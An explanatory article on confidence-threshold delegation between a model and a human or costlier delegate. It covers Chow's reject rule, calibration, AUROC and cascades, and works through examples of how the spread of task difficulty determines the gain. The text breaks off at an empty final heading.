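# Confidence-threshold delegation and how its value depends on the distribution of task difficulty

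## What confidence-threshold delegation is

Confidence-threshold delegation is a way of dividing work between a machine-learning model and a person or another system. The model attempts every task and gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. If the score meets a set threshold, the model's answer stands; otherwise the task goes to the person or other system, which is usually slower or more expensive. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes how online platforms moderate posts this way, with a model catching the obviously prohibited material and people judging the ambiguous cases.

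Breast-cancer screening is a good example. In the Dutch national programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues used stored exams to test an arrangement in which a model reads first. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes the method. For each exam, the model estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability was. When uncertainty was low, a low probability meant a normal result and a high probability meant a recall for more tests. All other exams went to two radiologists as before. The researchers chose their thresholds on one half of 41,469 exams and tested them on the other half. The model alone handled 38% of the exams, while recalls stayed at about 24 per 1,000 and detected cancers at between 6.6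 and 6.7 per 1,000.

Two exams show how the threshold works. A 67-year-old woman with an invasive cancer got a malignancy score of 40, too low for a recall, so the model alone would have missed her cancer. But her uncertainty score was 0.86, which counted as uncertain, so her exam would have gone to the radiologists. A 52-year-old woman with a ductal carcinoma in situ got a malignancy score of 30 and an uncertainty score of 0.57, which counted as certain. Hers was the only screen-detected cancer that the arrangement would have missed by relying on the model alone.

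In general, a *first model* answers a task, and some method gives the answer a *confidence score*. A rule compares the score with a fixed threshold to decide whether the system keeps the answer or hands the task to a *delegate*, which can be a person or another system. Each handoff is called a *deferral*.

Sometimes a model produces the score along with its answer. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) presents decision models that take a question with a list of options and output a probability for every option in a single pass. The option with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the confidence. The mammography team did not trust the equivalent number in their own model because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so they computed a separate measure of uncertainty.

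### Where the declined task goes

Researchers use different names for these arrangements depending on what happens to a declined task and when the decision is made.

In *selective prediction*, the model either answers or outputs "don't know", and the method doesn't cover what happens to unanswered inputs. Deferral sends them to a person, whose answers become the system's answers, so the person's mistakes count as well as the model's. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed this for mammograms in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, under the name decision referral.

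A *cascade* tries models in order of cost, starting with the cheapest. If a model's answer passes a check, the cascade stops; otherwise, the task goes to the next model. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade from commercial language models in *FrugalGPT*. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes its parts as a small trained model that scores each answer, a threshold for stopping, and an optimiser that picks the order of the models and the threshold at each stage.

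A *router* chooses which model answers before any model has tried the task. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, call this a pre-generation decision and the check inside a cascade a post-generation one. A cascade pays for the cheap model's attempt even on tasks that then move up, whereas a router pays only for the model it picks. But the cascade has an actual answer to inspect, while the router has to rely on the query and what its designers know about the models. Many working systems combine the two approaches.

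Delegation is also just one way for people and models to share work. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish it from assistance, where a person sees the model's output and then decides, and combination, where a formula merges the person's answer with the model's. Under delegation, either the person or the model answers each task alone, so it is the only one of the three that spares the person from looking at most tasks.

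The idea goes back to machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a character reader should reject a badly printed character instead of naming it, which engineers called the reject option. In 1970, by then at IBM, he analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name selective classification and studied which trade-offs are achievable when the underlying probabilities, which Chow had assumed were known, are unknown. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to deep networks, using a threshold that keeps the error rate under a chosen limit with high probability. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel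 (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced *learning to defer*, which trains the handover rule on the errors of both the model and the delegate. Cascades of paid language models followed in 2023 with FrugalGPT, which matched the best single model at up to 98% lower cost.

### Measuring it on ten answers

The table below illustrates the standard measures with ten invented answers from a first model, ordered from most to least confident. The last two columns give the results of setting the threshold at each row's score, so that the model keeps that answer and all those above it.

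| Answer | Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | yes | 10% | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | 0.96 | yes | 20% | 0/2 = 0% |
| 3 | 0.93 | yes | 30% | 0/3 = 0% |
| 4 | 0.88 | yes | 40% | 0/4 = 0% |
| 5 | 0.85 | no | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| 6 | 0.75 | yes | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| 7 | 0.70 | yes | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| 8 | 0.62 | no | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| 9 | 0.58 | yes | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
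| 10 | 0.55 | no | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

*Coverage* is the share of tasks that the first model answers itself, and the rest is the deferral rate. *Selective risk* is the error rate on the tasks it keeps. Geifman and El-Yaniv write the definitions with a selection function g(x), equal to 1 when the model keeps task x and 0 when it declines:

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(x) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

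Here E is the average over all tasks, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. With the threshold at 0.70, the model keeps seven answers, one of which is wrong, so coverage is 70% and selective risk is 14%.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. The curve is jagged with only ten answers but usually much smoother with larger samples. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. It misclassified about 6.5% of the images at full coverage. On test images, the error fell to 4.9% at 96% coverage, 1.5% at 85% and 0.9% at 79%.

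Selective risk doesn't include the delegate's errors. At the 0.70 threshold, three tasks go to the delegate, two of which the first model got wrong. The whole system makes one error in ten tasks if the delegate gets all three right, and four if the delegate gets all three wrong, which is worse than the three errors the first model makes without deferring. Selective risk is 14% in both cases.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The table has seven correct answers and three wrong ones, which makes 21 pairs. Four correct answers outscore the wrong answer at 0.85, six outscore the one at 0.62, and all seven outscore the one at 0.55, so the AUROC is 17/21, or 0.81. A score with no information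 would have an AUROC of 0.5. Medical papers often report an area under the curve for how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones instead. In the mammography study, that figure is 0.96 on the exams where the model was certain and 0.87 where it was not.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its answers with a score near 0.8 are correct. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If each half of the table is a bin, the top five answers have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12, and the bottom five have an average confidence of 0.64 and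 an accuracy of 0.60, a gap of 0.04. The expected calibration error is therefore 0.08, all of it from overconfidence, since confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins. For comparison, Allahyar and colleagues report 2.0% for their 27-billion-parameter model on the October 2026 edition of a leaderboard, where a competing model, Jev 1.14, had 8.0%.

Calibration and sorting power are separate properties, and a score can have one without the other. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so AUROC is still 0.81 and the risk-coverage curve does not move, but the scores now average 39% for a model that is right 70% of the time. A spam filter that gives every message a 30% chance of being spam, in a mailbox where 30% of messages are spam, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help choose which messages a person should check. Nalisnick and colleagues call this marginal calibration,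 the weakest form. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that a score only has to rank tasks to pick out which ones to defer. The actual probabilities start to matter when the threshold is calculated from costs.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and a rejection costs c. For a given input, let p be the probability of the most likely class. Answering with that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, and any other class would do worse. So:

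expected cost of answering = 1 − p

expected cost of rejecting = c

Chow's rule is to reject when 1 − p > c, or equivalently when p < 1 − c, because rejecting then has the lower expected loss. With c = 0.2, a two-class model should answer "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answer "negative" when it is below 0.2, and reject in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this example to show that a method only has to determine which side of the threshold an input falls on. Whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference to the decision.

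Costs in other units reduce to the same form. If the three outcomes cost W(correct), W(error) and W(reject), the c in the rule becomes

(W(reject) − W(correct)) / (W(error) − W(correct)).

If a misread cheque costs a bank 5 euros, a clerk's check costs 50 cents and a correct reading costs nothing, then c is 0.1 and the machine should send the clerk any cheque it reads with confidence below 0.9. With two classes, the top probability is never below one half, so rejection is never worthwhile when c is above 0.5.

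Chow went beyond the cost argument and proved that no other rule with the same rejection rate makes fewer errors. Chow's 1970 paper also shows that the slope of the curve of errors against rejections equals minus the threshold c, because tasks right at the boundary have a probability c of being wrong. At c = 0.2, rejecting another 100 tasks removes about 20 errors, and the other 80 tasks would have been right. At c = 0.05, it removes about five errors. Each further cut in the error rate therefore requires more rejections than the one before.

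The same reasoning lets an operator estimate the error rate without checking any answers, by averaging 1 − p over the answers kept. Chow recommended this because finding undetected errors required expensive human inspection. The estimate is reliable only if the probabilities are accurate. In the table above, it predicts 2.2 errors in ten answers, but there were 3.

The rule's first big assumption is that the class probabilities are known. Chow took them as given, but a real model only estimates them, and if the estimates are off, a threshold of 1 − c no longer gives the best trade-off. With c = 0.15 in the table, the threshold is 0.85 and the model keeps its top five answers, one of which is wrong. The average loss from keeping them is 0.20 per answer, compared with 0.15 for rejecting them.

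The second assumption is that every rejection carries the same penalty. That seems reasonable for a cheque reader, whose rejected characters went to a rescan or to manual inspection, because a clerk can read most printed digits about equally well. But the rule has no term for who answers next or how well. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but is inaccurate on the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even less accurate on them, the patient is better off with the model's answer. Madras and colleagues prove that ordinary rejection is the special case of learning to defer in which the delegate's loss is the same on every task. Where that loss varies, the comparison must also include the delegate's chance of being right.

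### Difficulty depends on who is answering

The melanoma example works because the same image can be hard for a doctor and less hard for a model. *Difficulty* is the probability that a given answerer gets a task wrong, so a task's difficulty can differ between the first model and the delegate. Some routers account for this, including IRT-Router, one of the systems that Moslem and Kelleher survey. It uses item response theory, which comes from educational testing, to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each query. It then combines the two to predict the chance that a given model will answer a given query correctly.

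The probability that a model gets a task wrong describes a group of tasks that are indistinguishable given the available information, so it applies even if the model would always be right or always be wrong on any particular task. If a model gets 60% of a certain kind of blurry scan right, and nothing in its output distinguishes its successes from its failures, then each such scan has a difficulty of 0.4 for that model. Better information can split the group into smaller groups with different difficulties.

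The *difficulty distribution* is how these probabilities vary across the tasks a system receives. People often confuse three situations in which they don't vary.

If every task is easy, with a 2% chance of going wrong, there is very little error to remove and no harder tasks to separate out with a threshold.

When all the tasks are equally hard and the first model fails on 95% of them, it makes sense to delegate every task, provided the delegate is good enough to justify the cost. That choice can be made from the average error rates of the model and the delegate, without a confidence score.

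Or every task can have the same chance of error, say 40%. A confidence score can't help here, though people expect it to because there are so many errors to catch. A calibrated score is 0.6 on every task, so deferring half the tasks by confidence leaves a 40% error rate on the rest, the same as deferring half at random. Suppose instead that half the tasks have a 2% chance of error and half have a 78% chance. The average error rate is still 40%, so overall accuracy is the same. But if the score separates the two halves, deferring the harder half cuts the error rate on the rest to 2%.

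Chow's 1970 paper gives an example with both sorts of task. A machine takes one measurement from each character. Values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one class of character and between 0.5 and 2.5 for the other, and the classes are equally common. Five characters in eight have values that only one class can produce, so the machine cannot get them wrong. The other three in eight fall in the overlap, where the best guess is wrong one time in three. The machine can accept all of the overlap and err on one in eight of all characters, or reject all of it and make no errors. No threshold gives a result in between, because every character in the overlap has the same probability of error. Chow could reject only some of them by picking at random.

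## Estimating what delegation can gain from the spread of difficulty

Delegating tasks can raise accuracy for two reasons. The delegate may be better than the first model on average, in which case delegating even a random selection of tasks helps. The confidence score may also identify the tasks where the delegate improves on the first model most, which increases the gain. A before-and-after comparison shows only the combined gain, so an evaluation needs three baselines to separate the two effects.

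The *best single answerer* is the first model or the delegate, whichever is more accurate when it handles every task. A system less accurate than this is worth using only if it costs less. *Random deferral* delegates the same share of tasks as the rule being evaluated but picks them at random, so any accuracy the rule gains over it comes from the choice of tasks. If the first model's accuracy is a1, the delegate's is a2 and the deferral rate is r, random deferral has an accuracy of (1 − r)·a1 + r·a2. *Oracle deferral* delegates exactly the tasks where the first model is wrong and the delegate is right, so no real rule can be more accurate.

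### Five workloads

The system defers 300 of the 1,000 tasks in each invented workload below. In the mixed workload, the score ranks every hard task below every easy one but carries no other information.

| Workload | First model alone | Delegate alone | 30% deferred at random | 30% deferred by confidence | Oracle deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: model at 98% on 700 tasks, 38% on 300 | 80% | 95% | 84.5% | 97.1% | 99% |
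| Even: model at 80% on every task | 80% | 95% | 84.5% | 84.5% | 99% |
| Easy: model at 99% on every task | 99% | 95% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 99.95% |
| Hard for both | 20% | 25% | 21.5% | 21.5% | 40% |
| Hard for the model only | 20% | 95% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 96% |

The oracle column is calculated without the limit of 300 deferrals and on the assumption that, within each kind of task, the delegate's mistakes are independent of the first model's.

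In the mixed workload, the first model gets 686 of the easy tasks and 114 of the hard ones right, for a total of 800. If the delegate takes the 300 hard tasks, it gets 285 right, and the total rises to 971. If it takes a random 300 instead, the first model gets 560 of the other 700 right, and the total is 845. Delegating at random therefore adds 4.5 percentage points, and choosing the hard tasks adds another 12.6. With all the hard tasks deferred, the system also beats the delegate working alone, because the first model is slightly better than the delegate on easy tasks. It keeps that advantage only if more than 265 of the 300 deferred tasks are hard. If only 200 are, accuracy drops to 91.1%.

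The even workload has the same average accuracy, the same delegate and the same number of errors to catch. But deferring any 300 tasks helps as much as deferring any other 300, so using the confidence score to choose them adds nothing to the 4.5 points gained from random deferral.

When every task is easy, delegation lowers accuracy from 99% to 97.8%, because the first model is right 99% of the time and the delegate only 95%. When the tasks are hard for both, 300 calls to the delegate produce only 15 more right answers. When they are hard only for the first model, the delegate helps a great deal, but it makes more sense to drop the first model and send the delegate all 1,000 tasks than to use a threshold.

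Real workloads can resemble the mixed one. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer et al., 2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors check for diabetic eye disease. Doctors made errors on about 5.5% of them and an algorithm on 4%. The algorithm made no errors on roughly 40% of the photographs and far more than average on a small set. Giving doctors some of the photographs and the algorithm the rest cut the error rate to about 3.5%, lower than with full automation. The choice of cases explains only part of that gain, because automating the rest also let several doctors look at each remaining photograph.

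### What an oracle gap leaves out

The mixed and even workloads have the same oracle accuracy, 99%, but the best policy for the even workload, sending every task to the delegate, reaches only 95%. Teng-Ruei Chen's *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026) explains the gap. A language model usually samples its answers, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Oracle accuracy calculated from recorded answers includes that luck. In Chen's example, ten models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem. If their successes are independent, at least one model succeeds 65% of the time, but any single model chosen beforehand succeeds only 10% of the time.

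A large oracle gap therefore shows only that right answers exist somewhere in the pool, not that a rule can find them in advance. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) makes the same distinction. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compares 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and finds that many of them level off at a similar accuracy, far below the oracle. Those routers predict success from the question alone. The paper suggests adding evidence from a first attempt, such as the model's confidence in it, which a confidence threshold already uses. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) simulates a router that has the true difficulty labels to find out how much difficulty-based routing could save at best.

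Chen's limit of 10% applies only to rules that commit to a model before seeing its answer. A cascade sees the answer first, so it may be able to separate good answers from bad ones even when the tasks are equally hard beforehand. Suppose a model writes programs, succeeds on every task 80% of the time, and a quick test rejects exactly the incorrect programs. A cascade can then defer exactly the failures. For the even workload, "every task at 80%" therefore has to mean that each answer still has an 80% chance of being right after the system has looked at everything the score uses.

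### The gain from choosing

For a single threshold, Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, separate the two sources of gain exactly. Let D be 1 when the system defers a task and 0 otherwise, and let E1 and E2 be 1 when the first model and the delegate, respectively, would get it wrong. With average error rates e1 and e2, the error rate of the system is

(1 − r)·e1 + r·e2 − [Cov(D, E1) − Cov(D, E2)].

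The first two terms are the error rate if tasks were deferred at random. The bracket is the change in error rate from choosing which tasks to defer. Cov(D, E1) is the share of tasks that are both deferred and wrong, minus what that share would be if deferral were random. In the mixed workload, it is 0.3 × 0.62 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.126. Cov(D, E2) is zero because the delegate is equally accurate on all tasks. The error rate is therefore 0.14 + 0.015 − 0.126 = 0.029.

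Zellinger and Thomson call Cov(D, E1) the cascade error reduction. It helps explain why the most accurate model isn't always the best first model in a cascade. On hard mathematics questions, Llama 3.1 405B did worse alone than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but it made a better first model because it was better at judging its own answers.

The covariance depends on where the threshold is. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, removes that dependence by averaging over every deferral rate from 0 to 100%. For two models, the average gain in accuracy over random deferral is

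a1(1 − a1)(AUROC1 − ½) − a2(1 − a2)(AUROC2 − ½).

AUROC1 measures how well the first model's score separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones, and AUROC2 measures how well the same score separates the tasks the delegate gets right from those it gets wrong.

To prove this, we rank the tasks by confidence score, from ρ = 0 for the least confident to ρ = 1 for the most confident. The system defers a task of rank ρ whenever the deferral rate exceeds ρ, so it defers that task at a fraction 1 − ρ of all rates. Random deferral, averaged over all rates, defers each task half the time. Deferring by score therefore adds ½ − ρ to the fraction of the time a task is deferred. Each extra deferral changes the result by U2 − U1, where U1 and U2 are 1 if the system and the delegate, respectively, answer correctly and 0 if they don't. Averaging the product of these two differences over all tasks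 gives Cov(U1, ρ) − Cov(U2, ρ).

Each covariance can then be written in terms of an AUROC. If a variable is 1 with probability a, its covariance with ρ is a(1 − a) times the difference in average rank between right and wrong answers, and that difference equals AUROC − ½.

In the mixed workload, AUROC1 is 0.894 rather than 1 because the score doesn't distinguish right from wrong answers within the easy tasks, which include 14 errors, or within the hard ones, which include 114 right answers. The first term is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.394 = 0.063, and the second is zero because the first model's score is unrelated to the delegate's errors. The average gain is therefore 6.3 points. The gain at a 30% deferral rate is twice that, 12.6 points, because the advantage over random deferral rises linearly from zero to its peak at 30%, then falls linearly to zero when every task is delegated.

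#### Accuracy near 0 or 1

The factor a1(1 − a1) limits the gain from even a perfect confidence score. With AUROC1 at 1 and a delegate of constant accuracy, the average gain is a1(1 − a1)/2, which is 12.5 points when the first model is right half the time, 8 points at 80% accuracy, 2.4 at 95% and 0.5 at 99%. Accuracies of 20%, 5% and 1% give the same gains as 80%, 95% and 99%. The gain is small at both extremes because a first model that is nearly always right makes few errors to delegate, and one that is nearly always wrong gives few correct answers to keep.

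A small gain in accuracy can still remove a large share of the errors. If the first model is 99% accurate and a perfect confidence score means that only the 1% of tasks the model gets wrong are deferred, a good delegate removes nearly every error. That could be valuable in a cancer screening programme. But such a score is hard to achieve because it has to separate one wrong answer from 99 right ones, and each right answer deferred by mistake is lost if the delegate gets the task wrong.

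#### Equal difficulty

When every answer has the same chance of being right, given the information the score uses, right and wrong answers have the same distribution of scores. A random right answer then outscores a random wrong one half the time, so AUROC1 is ½ and the first term is zero whatever the accuracy.

A high AUROC in a test report usually means that the confidence score separates hard tasks from easy ones, but the score may not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) gives an example with two questions and ten responses to each, where the AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty responses but 0.5 within each question. This happens if the model gets nine of ten right on one question and one of ten on the other, and every response to a given question has the same score. Such a score works very well for delegation, because the hard question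 goes to the delegate, but it is useless for choosing the best of several answers to one question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses confidence to choose among answers, so it measures discrimination within each question separately. An operator who takes an AUROC from such a study needs to know whether it was measured across questions or within them, and whether the test mixed easy and hard questions in the same proportions as the real workload.

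The same logic holds for robot control. *When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) considers a fast controller that can call a slower, more resource-intensive module. If the risk of failure is constant over time, calling the module at fixed intervals is optimal, and a trigger that reacts to the robot's state gains nothing. In Zhang's simulations, the advantage of reacting vanished when risk was constant and grew as risk became more uneven. Zhang also proves that, for scores that follow two normal distributions with equal variance, a trigger with an AUROC of 0.5 does no better than a fixed schedule. On recorded data from a real system, a trigger with an AUROC of about 0.64 did modestly better. It skipped 38% of the slow calls overall but only 28% of those in episodes that ended in failure, where a fixed schedule would have skipped 38%.

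### How much spread is worth

If the delegate is equally accurate on every task, the value of choosing which tasks to delegate depends only on how widely the first model's success probability varies. Let p be that probability for a randomly chosen task. The best score ranks tasks by p, unless a score can also detect errors among equally difficult tasks. Ranking by p gives an average gain over random deferral of Cov(p, F), where F is the task's percentile rank by p.

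Now draw two tasks at random, with success probabilities p and p′. A task of rank F is the easier of the two with probability F, so the easier one has an average success probability of 2·E[p·F]. The two probabilities add up to 2·a1 on average, and the average gap between them is therefore

E|p − p′| = 4·E[p·F] − 2·a1.

Ranks average ½, so Cov(p, F) = E[p·F] − a1/2, which is a quarter of that gap. This gives a simple rule:

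best possible average gain = ¼ × the mean absolute difference in success probability between two random tasks.

In the mixed workload, two random tasks are of different kinds with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and their success probabilities then differ by 0.60. The mean difference is therefore 0.42 × 0.60 = 0.252, and a quarter of it is 0.063, which matches Bouchard's identity. In the even workload, the mean difference is zero. At an average accuracy of 80%, the spread is greatest when the model is certain to succeed on 80% of tasks and certain to fail on the rest. The rule then gives 0.08, so the mixed workload has most of the spread that its accuracy allows.

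The rule gives the average gain over all deferral rates, but it also limits the gain at any one rate. Deferring the least promising tasks first brings diminishing returns, so the advantage over random deferral never exceeds twice the average. If the delegate's accuracy is constant, an operator who finds a mean difference of 0.04 can expect choosing tasks by difficulty to add at most 2 percentage points of accuracy at any threshold.

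*Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) shows the effect of spread with the averages held fixed. In its example, doctors grading the severity of a disease are off by 0.75 grades on average and an algorithm by 0.5. Patients come in two equally common types, and the algorithm does better on the first. The combined system gives the doctor a weight of one quarter on the first type and three quarters on the second, which amounts to the doctor deciding those shares of cases. When the algorithm's average error is 0.35 on the first type and 0.65 on the second, and the doctor's is 1 and 0.5, the combined system's average error is 0.53, slightly worse than the algorithm alone. When the errors spread out to 0.2 and 0.8 for the algorithm and 1.15 and 0.35 for the doctor, the same weights give an average error of 0.45, which is better than either alone.

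### When the delegate struggles with the same tasks

The examples so far have mostly assumed a delegate that is equally accurate on all tasks. If the delegate also does worse on tasks that are hard for the first model, the second term of Bouchard's identity is no longer zero and reduces the gain. Suppose the delegate in the mixed workload is right on 98% of the easy tasks and 88% of the hard ones, which still averages 95%. The first model's score then also predicts the delegate's mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.72, so the second term is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.22, or about 0.0105. The average gain falls from 6.3 percentage points to 5.25. At a 30% deferral rate, the system is right 95.0% of the time instead of 97.1%.

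The delegate alone also achieves exactly 95.0%. Donahue and colleagues prove that a combined system can't beat both of its members if one of them is at least as good as the other on every type of task. Here the delegate equals the first model on the easy tasks and beats it on the hard ones, so delegation can't produce better answers than the delegate would alone. It can still save money, since it uses the delegate for only 30% of tasks. Donahue and colleagues also prove that a combined system can't beat both members when each member's error rate is constant across tasks.

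Delegation can help even when the same tasks are hard for both the first model and the delegate. In another of Donahue and colleagues' examples, the doctor and the algorithm both do worse on the same type of patient. The doctor is off by 1.48 grades on that type and 0.02 on the other, and the algorithm by 0.53 and 0.47. The combination still beats both because the doctor is much more accurate on the second type. The general condition for a gain compares the difference between their average errors with the covariance between the weight on the doctor and the doctor's relative advantage. A delegation rule therefore has to send the tasks on which the delegate improves on the first model, and these need not be the tasks on which the first model does worst.

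*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) measures how much extra computing effort helps with software repair on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source projects. Harder tasks tended to gain less, with a correlation of −0.78, and the hardest tasks showed no observed gain. Delegating these tasks first to a model that also finds them hard would mean paying for a stronger answerer with almost no benefit. Forecasts of difficulty from the bug report alone were hardly related to the gain, with correlations of −0.09 and 0.06 for two model families. The study varied the effort spent on a task, and a different model or a person could fail on different tasks. But it shows that "defer the hardest tasks" is a poor rule when the delegate resembles the first model. Similarly, in Bouchard's experiments with simulated scores, adding a third model to a cascade no longer helped when the scores mostly reflected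 shared difficulty.

### When a cascade saves money

A cascade pays for every model it calls, as Zellinger and Thomson's cost formula makes explicit. If the first model costs c1 per task and the delegate c2, the average cost per task is c1 + r·c2. Sending everything straight to the delegate costs c2. The cascade is cheaper only while

r < 1 − c1/c2.

If the first model costs 1 per task and the delegate costs 5, the limit is a deferral rate of 80%. At a 30% deferral rate, the cascade costs 2.5 per task, half as much as using the delegate alone. At 80% both cost 5, and at 100% the cascade costs 6 because every first attempt is discarded. The limit falls as the two prices get closer, and is 50% if the delegate costs 2.

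The mixed and even workloads both cost 2.5 per task at a 30% deferral rate, but they differ in how much each additional right answer costs. Deferring a hard task in the mixed workload costs 5 and raises the chance of a right answer from 38% to 95%, so each extra right answer costs about 9. In the even workload, deferring a task raises the chance only from 80% to 95%, so each extra right answer costs about 33. When the deferred tasks are hard for both models, each extra right answer costs 100.

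These calculations assume that the delegate costs as much on deferred tasks as on any others. It often costs more, since hard questions tend to need longer answers, and Bouchard notes that policies with equal deferral rates need not have equal costs. Suppose the delegate's cost averages 5 over all tasks but is 10 on the hard 30%. The cascade then costs 1 + 3 = 4 per task, and the saving shrinks from a half to a fifth. A few very long answers can account for most of the cost. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) reports a test of three language models on 500 mathematics problems, in which 31 of 45,000 responses hit the length limit. For one model, such responses made up 60% of a cost measure based on squared length.

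### Estimating the spread from a pilot sample

An operator can estimate all of this from a few hundred tasks drawn from the real workload, if someone can establish the right answers. Both the first model and the delegate should attempt every one of these tasks, including those the first model is confident about. Otherwise the operator can't tell whether the delegate would have done worse on them.

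The basic record is a two-by-two table of who is right: both, only the first model, only the delegate, or neither. Deferral changes the outcome only when exactly one of them is right. But the table has to be split by confidence, because the overall counts can't distinguish the mixed workload from the even one. These are the expected counts for the mixed workload, rounded:

| | Both right | Only first model right | Only delegate right | Both wrong |
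|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 most confident | 652 | 34 | 13 | 1 |
| 300 least confident | 108 | 6 | 177 | 9 |
| All 1,000 | 760 | 40 | 190 | 10 |

Handing over the 300 least confident tasks gains 177 right answers and loses 6, a net gain of 171, which raises accuracy from 80% to 97.1%. Handing over the others as well would lose another 21. The even workload has the same bottom row, but handing over its 300 least confident tasks gains only 57 right answers and loses 12, a net gain of 45. A second form of Bouchard's identity uses the columns for tasks that only one of the two models gets right. In this form, the gain is large when the confidence score ranks the tasks that only the delegate gets right low and those that only the first model gets right high.

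A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the delegate's advantage. With 300 tasks, a net advantage of 15 points over the first model has a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. On the 90 tasks where the first model is least confident, the advantage is 57 points, with a margin of about 11.

#### Repeated attempts

If the first model samples its answers, running it several times on each task gives a direct estimate of p. Chen ran each model 30 times on each of the 500 mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B, which averaged 76% accuracy, solved 260 problems every time and 195 some of the time, and never solved the other 45. Nemotron Nano 9B, a small reasoning model that averaged 96%, solved 433 every time and 65 some of the time, and never solved the other 2.

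Applying the quarter rule to these counts gives a rough estimate of what selection could gain with a delegate of constant accuracy. Even without the exact rates for the in-between problems, the best average gain is between 7.3 and 9.1 points for Llama and between 1.7 and 1.9 for Nemotron Nano. Chen's calculation for the whole pool also shows that little improvement is possible when a model is already close to perfect accuracy. Always calling Nemotron Nano gets 96.13%, and picking the best of the three models for each problem, using their measured success rates, gets 97.40%, a gain of 1.27 points.

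Estimating success rates from only a few attempts per task makes difficulty look more spread out than it is. If every task has a true success probability of 0.8, five attempts at each will still produce some tasks with five successes and some with two or three. Applying the quarter rule to those raw rates gives an estimated gain of 4.8 points, although the true gain is zero. With 30 attempts per task, the estimate is still about 2 points too high. Ranking the tasks on half of the attempts and measuring success on the other half avoids this bias, because luck in the ranking doesn't carry over into the result.

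Two attempts per task are enough for a first check. The share of tasks on which both attempts succeed, minus the square of the average accuracy, estimates the variance of p. In the mixed workload, both attempts succeed on 71.6% of tasks, so the variance is 0.716 − 0.64 = 0.076. In the even workload, both succeed on 64%, so the variance is zero.

Repeated attempts show how much difficulty varies, but not whether any available score tracks that variation. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times has a p of zero on that task, but may still be entirely confident in that answer. The AUROC of the actual score on the pilot tasks, together with the two accuracies, shows how much of the possible gain delegating by that score achieves.

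#### Item response models

Item response theory, the method behind IRT-Router, can pool results when many models or people have each attempted only some of the tasks. In its simplest version, the chance of a right answer is 1/(1 + e^(difficulty − ability)). Suppose a first model has ability 0 and a delegate has ability 2. They succeed 95% and 99% of the time on a task with difficulty −3, 27% and 73% on one with difficulty 1, and 0.7% and 5% on one with difficulty 5. The delegate adds about 46 percentage points on the middle task but only about 4 on each of the others, so a threshold that starts with the least confident answers would defer near-hopeless tasks first.

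This version is seriously limited for planning delegation because it puts tasks in one order of difficulty for everybody and treats an answerer with more ability as better at every task. By Donahue and colleagues' result, a system that fits this version can never be more accurate than its better member, so an operator who uses it rules out in advance the kind of gain found in the mixed workload. Models with several kinds of ability avoid this but need more data. According to *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), it is still largely an open question whether a single consistent ranking of difficulty exists for AI systems.

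### Why human ratings of difficulty can mislead

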